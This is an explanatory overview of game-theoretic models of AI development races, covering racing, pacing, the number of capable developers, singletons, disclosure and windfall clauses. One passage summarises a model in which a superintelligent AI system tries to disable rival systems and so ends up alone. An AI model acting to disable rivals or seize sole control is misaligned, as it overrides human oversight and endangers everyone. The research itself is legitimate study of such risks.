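# Regimes of AI development: racing, coordination, and few or many capable actors

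## What distinguishes one regime of AI development from another

A regime of AI development is a lasting pattern in how companies, states and other groups build the most capable AI systems. Regimes differ in the number of capable actors, meaning those that can build or run systems at the capability level in question, and in how those actors behave towards each other.

The pattern matters because testing a system before release and studying how people might misuse it take time, and a developer that spends that time may lose its place to one that does not. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated this as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to gain by taking less. The problem became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the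 AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, record that the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already ahead.

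### Number and behaviour

Regimes of AI development differ in how actors behave and in how many of them hold the leading capabilities. Writers on AI often present "an arms race", "coordination" and "a multipolar world" as rival forecasts, although the first two describe conduct and the third describes the number of leading actors. An actor races when it develops as fast as possible, at the expense of safety if that gains speed. Actors coordinate when each holds back because the others do, with or without a formal agreement. In a multipolar structure, several actors hold the leading capabilities, while under wide distribution very many do, including small groups. Racing and coordination can each occur in either structure, which gives four combinations.

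| | Actors race | Actors hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Few capable actors** | The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 |
| **Very many capable actors** | A price war in a market with many sellers | Safety inspections that the US nuclear power industry runs on itself |

The same two states appear twice in the top row because their conduct changed between the arms race and the treaty, though their number did not. The change was only partial, since the treaty limited missile defences while the two governments kept competing in other weapons. Restraint in AI could be just as partial. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree to keep up their spending on safety and still compete on research.

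History offers only approximate examples for the bottom row, because even an industry of many companies has few actors compared with a world in which small groups hold dangerous tools. In a price war, each seller cuts its price because the others have cut theirs, until prices approach the cost of production. Buyers gain, and antitrust law exists partly to protect such competition. The fear about AI is that developers would cut safety instead of price. An example of coordination in this row is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to Askell and colleagues, it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with sanctions.

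Whether AI development is multipolar or widely distributed depends on the capability level. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as actors, and describes their number as large and growing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model only two states because, they argue, very few places have the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Both descriptions can be right, because the same industry can be multipolar at its leading edge and widely distributed just behind it. A claim about the number of actors is therefore of little use unless it specifies the capability level.

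The number of capable actors influences how they behave but does not determine it. Roussel and colleagues expect that extra players would shrink the range of conditions in which a halt to development is stable. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, a 2020 paper that uses an evolutionary model, gives some reason to doubt this. It concludes that small, decentralised groups may help to sustain cooperation, because actors inclined to cooperate can join one another, do well and spread their example, though cooperation can fail even there.

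### The single actor, and where the vocabulary comes from

The limiting case of the grid is a single capable actor with nobody to race against. This is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could all qualify. Bostrom saw the end of dangerous arms races as one of a singleton's main attractions. The main danger he saw was that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. The nearest thing to a historical attempt was the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed an international Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear materials.

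Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be one firm or state, but it could also consist of many independent agents who all follow a single self-enforcing moral code. Many capable actors who coordinated perfectly would then count as a singleton. Counting capable actors, rather than decision-making agencies at the top, keeps the number of actors separate from how well they coordinate.

In 2005, Bostrom contrasted a singleton with a "multipolar world" of opposing agencies, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made singleton and multipolar outcomes the standard pair in writing about AI. Scholars of international relations have older theories of polarity among states. The vocabulary for how actors behave owes much to *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe took "large gains from relative advantage" as the defining feature of a technology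 race. When the gains are that large, actors will trade away safety or transparency to get ahead. He also asked whether a "cooperating multipolar world" could keep AI safe or whether safety would require concentrated power. In his phrase, "multipolar" describes the number of actors and "cooperating" describes their conduct.

### Two dilemmas in one table

Game theory offers a way to work out which behaviour can last. Roussel and colleagues explain the basic idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than sit alone in their favourite. If one friend goes to the first shop, the other's best response is to go there too. A best response is the choice that gives an actor the best outcome, given what the others do. When every actor's choice is a best response to the others' choices, no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the combination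 is a Nash equilibrium. The example has two Nash equilibria, one with both friends at the first shop and one with both at the second.

In this example, two developers each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 5 (prisoner's dilemma) or 3 (trust dilemma) | 2 |

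The version with 5 is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing yields 5 and holding back yields 4. If the rival races, racing yields 2 and holding back yields 1. Racing is the best response either way, so the only equilibrium is that both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both held back.

If racing against a rival that holds back yields 3 instead of 5, restraint becomes the better response to that rival, because it yields 4. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, yielding 2 rather than 1. Mutual restraint is therefore now an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one. The game has become a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

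Much of the argument over whether an AI race is inevitable is about the value in that one cell, because people can agree on all the game theory and still disagree about how good it is to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states are in a trust dilemma. Someone who thinks the first state to finish would gain lasting supremacy, at a tolerable risk, would put the 5 in that cell.

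### How a regime changes

The payoff for racing alone is a parameter, meaning that the actors take it as given when they choose. In the table, lowering it from 5 to 4.5 leaves the developers in a prisoner's dilemma with a single equilibrium. Lowering it further, to 3.5, makes lasting restraint possible because it falls below 4, the payoff for mutual restraint. That value is a threshold, a point at which the set of equilibria changes after staying the same over a range of the parameter.

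The number of capable actors can also depend on a threshold. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI system or several will survive if the first tries to disable its rivals. In their simplest model, the first system ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the second system's lag and defence time combined. With a lag of 15 days and a defence time of 3, lengthening the attack from 17 days to 19 changes the outcome from one surviving system to more than one.

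Gradual shifts happen between thresholds. If a developer in the trust dilemma puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better only if *p* is above one half. If the payoff for racing alone rises to 3.5, the developer needs to be more than two-thirds sure, and at 3.8 more than five-sixths sure. The same two equilibria exist throughout, but restraint requires more and more trust, and an observer who watched only the developers' conduct would not notice the change until restraint broke down.

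The regime can also change while every number in the table stays the same. At a payoff of 3, two developers hold back if each is 60 percent sure that the other will, but race if each is only 40 percent sure. A rumour could be enough to lower their confidence that far. Askell and colleagues describe how distrust can then build, because a company that visibly loses trust in another gives the other reason to lose trust in return. The developers may therefore move from one equilibrium to the other without any new technology or larger prize to explain it.

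All three kinds of change appear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and greater patience each widen the range of conditions in which pacing can last, or at least do not narrow it. The model has two cutoffs for the level of risk. Below the lower one, firms that start level with each other at the edge of safety cannot keep pacing forever in equilibrium, and above the upper one, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Firms that start level there would both prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the outcome depends on how its rival responds.

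Parameters alone therefore don't always determine the regime, because the same range can support two. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurances alone don't help, and somebody has to change the payoffs, for example through liability law that makes unsafe racing expensive. In a trust dilemma, credible evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough to secure restraint. Having two possible regimes in one range also makes a race easier to enter than to leave. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, restraint collapses. If it later falls back to 3, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and developers that have learned to expect racing have no reason to stop.

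### What such a model can establish

A model of this kind shows which combinations of conduct are stable under given payoffs and choices, and how changing one parameter makes restraint easier or harder. That is enough to refute some confident claims. Anyone who says that self-interest makes a race inevitable has to specify which payoffs make it so, because the trust dilemma shows that preferring winning to losing is not sufficient.

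The payoffs have to come from outside the model. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge carry considerable uncertainty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that nobody can yet assign precise values to their attack, defence and lag times. Finding two equilibria also does not show which one the actors will reach.

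Some of the simplifications bias the models in a known direction. Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish its absence, which is why Askell and colleagues think that one-shot games err towards pessimism. Other simplifications could bias the results either way. Real companies can hold back by degrees, neglect safety unintentionally, or misread what a rival is doing, and the race may have no finishing line and so no single prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race and leave out the social setting, including arrangements that could favour cooperation, such as joint safety testing between laboratories. A model that assumes a race can show what would end it, but is poor evidence that a race is under way.

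## How competition lowers safety, and what each extra competitor adds

In the table of two dilemmas, a developer either raced or held back. Real developers choose how much care to take, and there are usually more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short model with both features. The model shows how much safety rational teams give up to win, and how that amount depends on the number of teams. Several later writers have extended it.

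### A race with a single winner

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means slower progress, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

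A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if the winning system causes a disaster, whoever built it. If a rival wins with a working system, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equal, and the only equilibrium is for all of them to take no precautions.

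In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI research of their day was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. In this case, all teams are in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is that the team's system becomes more likely to fail by ε. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

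*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

In this calculation, the number of teams affects only the downside of cutting a corner. With twice as many teams, cutting a corner improves a team's chance of winning by the same ε/µ, but the team is half as likely to be the one whose system fails as a result. An extra competitor therefore lowers safety even if nobody becomes more hostile or more ambitious, because each team's care has less effect on how the race ends.

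### From four teams to five

If µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, full safety lasts as long as half the number of teams is no more than 2, so up to four teams. A fifth team lowers the safety level to 0.8 and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 20 percent. With eight teams, the risk is 50 percent.

Safety falls gradually past a threshold. Enmity shows this more clearly than the number of teams does, because it can change by less than a whole step. With four teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.51 produces a risk of about 2 percent, and raising it to 0.55 produces about 9 percent. The teams have only one symmetric equilibrium for each set of parameter values, so a loss of trust can't push them into a second one, as it can for developers in a trust dilemma.

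Teams that know more behave differently. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability *x* then chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak teams gamble. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk of disaster is

1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*ne* − *e* + 1)) if µ is less than *ne* − *e* + 1,

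and (*ne* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least that large.

Under public information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking would give the runner-up an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if the leader wins, so it is worthwhile only if *es* is greater than Δ. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level that doesn't tempt the runner-up, and takes full precautions if the gap is at least *e*. The average risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) if µ is at least *e*.

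With µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 8 | 50% | 60% | 59% |

With four teams, public information raises the risk from zero to 39 percent, even though the teams' abilities and hostility haven't changed. A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in, while a leader that can see a rival close behind knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, where people would be better off not knowing something true. In their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the other values, and in the table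 the order reverses between five teams and eight.

Reading the table from the bottom up shows the effect of mergers. Combining eight ignorant teams into four removes the risk, while under public information it only lowers the risk from 59 to 39 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to influence the number of teams. Their formulas, however, draw a merged team's capability at random like any other team's, whereas a real merger pools talent and computing power. If the leader absorbed the runner-up, its lead would grow and it could take more precautions, but a merger between the second and third teams could bring them level with the leader and make the race more dangerous.

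### When an extra team lowers the risk

Under ignorance and under public information, adding teams always raises the risk once it is above zero. Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the risk falls from about 4.7 percent with two teams to about 4.0 percent with five.

Under private information, only teams that know they are weak cut corners, so a disaster requires a weak team to win. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5. With five, stiffer competition raises the cutoff to 3, and the winner is below it in 24 percent of races instead of 14. But a winner below the cutoff is the strongest of five weak teams, so it is usually close to the cutoff and gives up little safety. Its system fails one time in six on average, compared with one time in three when there are only two teams. The risk of disaster is the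 product of these two figures, and it is slightly lower with five teams.

The exception is narrow, since the same formula gives the lowest risk, about 3.1 percent, with three or four teams, and the risk rises to 6.4 percent with six and 21 percent with eight. Armstrong and colleagues consider splitting teams up useful only in very specific situations, and doing so would require some way to stop the new teams from remembering each other's capabilities.

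### What the model takes for granted

Each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh class this as a static game, so the model may share the pessimistic bias of other one-shot games. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others.

The teams also all have the same level of enmity. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. They add that enmity can be high because two states are already rivals or because the technology would shift so much power that losing is dangerous. If enmities differ, a team further behind may worry the leader more than the runner-up does. By the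 reasoning above, a rival twice as far behind as the runner-up but more than twice as hostile would force the leader to cut its safety more than the runner-up would.

Another simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, developers run many risky tests during the race, so even the eventual loser can do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser account for up to half of overall safety. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, and the typical loser is a weak state that has reduced safety to keep up. Each state chooses three-quarters of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner mattered, for example 0.6 instead of 0.8, if both states are ignorant of their capabilities, if enmity is 0.5, and if the loser counts as much as the winner.

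No team in the original model prefers a disaster to a rival's success, because Armstrong and colleagues cap enmity at 1. A team with an enmity above 1 would want to finish first even if its own system were certain to fail, so the danger would no longer give it a reason for caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that less extreme differences also matter. If some states mind a disaster less than others, even a careful state lowers its safety in response to a careless rival.

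The assumption most open to challenge is that safety always slows a team down and never helps it win. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that pay fees to a shared provider, where both the firms and the provider invest in safety. Competing firms in this model generally invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profits. The type of harm may explain why competition raises safety investment here but lowers safety in other models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or that fall on third parties. Competition could therefore improve the kind of safety that customers notice and pay for while weakening protection against a disaster that would hit everyone.

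### Knowing how strong the rival is

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, a state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the two-team version of the original.

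More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, a leader with a close rival has less reason to cut safety, since even a large cut would leave the result partly to chance, and its rival can then be more cautious too. Public information also shows a laggard when it is too far behind to compete, whereas a laggard that knows only its own weakness may take risks anyway, in case its rival is weak too. Races in which competitors don't know even their own capability remain at least as safe as those with private information.

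Their historical cases match both effects. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take, and it drastically raised its spending while safety got a smaller share. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own arsenal. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented that race. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it prompted President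 Eisenhower to speed up a programme he had treated as a low priority.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The researchers chose the cases themselves and judged how decisive each race was partly from how certain the participants sounded. They also concede that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races, so it is better evidence about effort than about danger. If they are right about the mechanism, though, developers who reveal their capabilities could calm an early race, when nobody is sure what works, but make a late one more dangerous. Separately, pacing is harder to sustain when a developer can hide its progress for a while.

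A wide gap is not always safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build, which is more likely to cause a disaster. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys nothing risky unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it takes the risk of deploying while still behind, because even its inferior technology has some chance of winning. In that case, the risk falls when the laggard catches up. In the earlier model with public information, by contrast, a narrower gap always means less safety, because a team with a lower score has no chance of winning.

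Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, an effect economists call risk compensation. If the strongest version becomes somewhat less dangerous, states that would have chosen a weaker version or waited may deploy it instead. When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so the effect appears even when the two states coordinate on the least dangerous outcome.

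### Sharing the prize

The number of teams is hard to control, but enmity depends partly on how the winner's gains are divided. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to the race model. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let *d* now be how bad a firm finds the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the enmity that guides the firms' choices by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). Firms then have less to gain from beating each other and choose more safety.

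In the worked example with five ignorant teams, full safety requires enmity to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If *d* is 0.2, a pledge of about 24 percent of the prize is enough. Eight teams would need to pledge about 56 percent.

In the model, firms often gain by signing the clause, because a smaller share of a safe prize can be worth more than a larger share of a dangerous one. Bova and colleagues consider firms that sign before they know their capabilities and then race under public information. With two firms, µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, even giving away the whole prize is better than having no clause if *d* is at most about 0.4. With eight firms, their formula puts the limit at about 0.77. Those eight firms would accept the clause even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory, because the race without it is so dangerous.

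A firm that joins early also seldom has reason to leave once it learns where it stands. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, which gains nothing from giving money away. One practical difficulty is that Bova and colleagues assume the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Another is that their calculations show firms could want such a deal, but not that anyone could enforce it. A winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to hold it to its promise.

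### Few firms or many

The models so far assign each team's capability at random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Splitting the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

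They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so while others are racing, it may as well join and hope to win. This could help explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and still spend billions on development. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everybody removes the pressure to keep up.

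When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the same cutoff. In a market below the critical size, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk, while above that size the risk rises. Limiting access to computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Jensen and colleagues (2023) study the related effects of computing prices and safety subsidies.

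Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. Each hopes to win business from the others by arriving earlier, and each considers only its own share of the damage its speed might cause them all. His model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4 percent. The contest for business accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 44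 percent.

These figures depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates. The effect of additional laboratories also depends on whether each one adds to the total hazard. If the industry's total hazard at a given research effort stays the same regardless of the number of laboratories, each one races harder as others join. If every laboratory brings its own hazard, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

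The economic models differ on how much one firm can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors will slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's calculations, competitors slow down only partway, so one laboratory's restraint lowers the risk much less than a common rule would. He adds that their response depends on how the prize is divided and might not reinforce the restraint at all.

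## When two developers race, hold back, or could do either

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to each other as they go, unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race. The possible regimes change at two levels of risk, which depend on how fast safety advances and how strongly profits respond to progress.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that races forever will therefore eventually pass the threshold. A firm that paces moves with the threshold at speed *g*.

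A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard is the rate at which this disaster arrives. At a constant hazard of 0.9, for example, the firms have about a 41 percent chance of getting through one unit of time without it. The hazard depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, so a second firm close behind does not add to the danger.

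A firm's profit at each moment is exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The parameter α is the rate at which profit grows with the firm's own progress, and β is the rate at which it falls with the rival's. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance at the same pace both earn more. A higher discount rate *r* means that firms give less weight to future profits.

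Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. With these values, a firm's profit grows by a factor of about 7.4 when its own capability rises by one unit, and shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 when its rival's does. A firm values profit earned one unit of time from now at 5 percent of the same profit earned now. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers for convenience, and the unit of time is not a year.

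### The two cutoffs

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without any danger, and each firm's future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) per unit of current profit. In the example this is 0.4. If both race forever, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a constant hazard λ works like extra impatience, and the value is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Comparing the two gives the lower cutoff. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

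λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the two firms give up by pacing together.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where a firm is ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces, it avoids the hazard while it stays ahead but gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. The rival progresses at the same rate either way, so β does not affect the leader's choice. If λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α, the leader does better to slow down for a while, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

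When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the rising hazard.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the results for three hazards. All values are per unit of the firm's initial profit, and the column for a lone slowdown assumes the leader starts on the threshold, 0.1 units ahead.

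| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows alone, then the race resumes | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.379 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

At a hazard of 0.4, both firms prefer a race to pacing together, although a perpetual race is certain to end in disaster, on average after 2.5 units of time. This case is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma, because in both of those the players would rather hold back together. Better monitoring or more trust would not change the outcome, since a firm can secure a payoff of 0.417 by racing, whatever its rival does. The outcome could change if the firms had more to lose from a disaster. In the model they lose only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support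 if they also bore some of society's losses.

At a hazard of 1.2, pacing is an equilibrium, but under the pacing strategies firms still race if they are too far above the threshold. Pausing there would stop their growth, while their existing systems would remain dangerous until safety caught up. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, firms level with each other pass this point when they are about 0.09 units above the threshold, or about 0.06 units at a hazard of 0.9. Two firms that start on the threshold and race get that far in less than a fifth of a unit of time, so restraint has to begin early, even where the danger is great enough to support it.

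### Why a lone slowdown fails

With a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat because its own slower progress exactly offsets the rival's faster progress, and the discounted value of this profit is 0.150. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, now without a lead, which adds a discounted 0.189. Slowing down gives the leader a short period of safety but loses its lead, and the total of 0.3396 is less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

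If the rival paces after drawing level, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. The possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so a leader that is unsure of its rival should try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will pace too is above about 17 percent. A leader with a larger lead gives up more by slowing down, so it needs a better chance. With a lead of 0.2, the chance has to be about 48 percent, and with a lead above roughly 0.29, the leader prefers to race even if it is certain that its rival would eventually pace. At a hazard of 1.2, though, a leader on the threshold gains from slowing down however far ahead it is.

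The pacing equilibrium is demanding for the leader, which must wait while the follower races to catch up. Its racing adds no danger, and if the follower went more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide to race instead. In this model, a leading company that calls for pacing would be offering to let its competitor catch up.

### Faster safety progress and patience

If safety advances at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.4 now lies between them, so pacing becomes possible, and a hazard of 0.9 lies above both. Firms that pace now move almost as fast as firms that race, so they give up less profit. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which gives firms less reason to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first, provided the hazard does not rise more and more steeply as the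 firms move away from the threshold.

Faster safety progress may not rule out a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' distance past the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do. This is because the firms then pull away from the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

Patience helps because a patient firm gives more weight to the later stages of a race, when the hazard is higher. If the hazard is constant, patience makes no difference, which is why *r* does not appear in either cutoff.

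### The threat of renewed racing

A simple rule, which game theorists call a grim trigger, can sustain pacing between the cutoffs. Each firm paces as long as both have always done so, and races forever once either stops pacing. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, if a firm stops pacing and the other responds immediately, the value of the first firm's future falls from 0.4 to 0.345.

A threat deters only if the firm making it would carry it out. Between the cutoffs it would, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The racing equilibrium that makes this region dangerous therefore also enforces restraint there. Fudenberg and Koh show that the rule works for many other profit functions. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level on the threshold can pace permanently if and only if neither would gain more by racing at any later point.

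The rule is harsh because the punishment exposes both firms to disaster. Firms in the model observe each other perfectly, so they never punish by mistake. Real companies might misread a rival's new product or burst of hiring and punish it wrongly. Both would then gain by going back to pacing, but if each expected the other to relent, the threat would deter less.

### Hidden progress

The threat also depends on each firm noticing in time when the other starts racing, but companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a model stays hidden for a time *L* after a firm develops it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead in the race that follows.

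Between the cutoffs, pacing then lasts only if *L* is no longer than a critical lag *L*\*, at which secretly racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, *L*\* is about 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would be about 0.3 units ahead, with profits about 36 percent higher than in a race between equals. The critical lag falls quickly as the hazard falls, to about 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can last however long the lag is. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms that fear disaster only a little need to detect each other's cheating almost at once.

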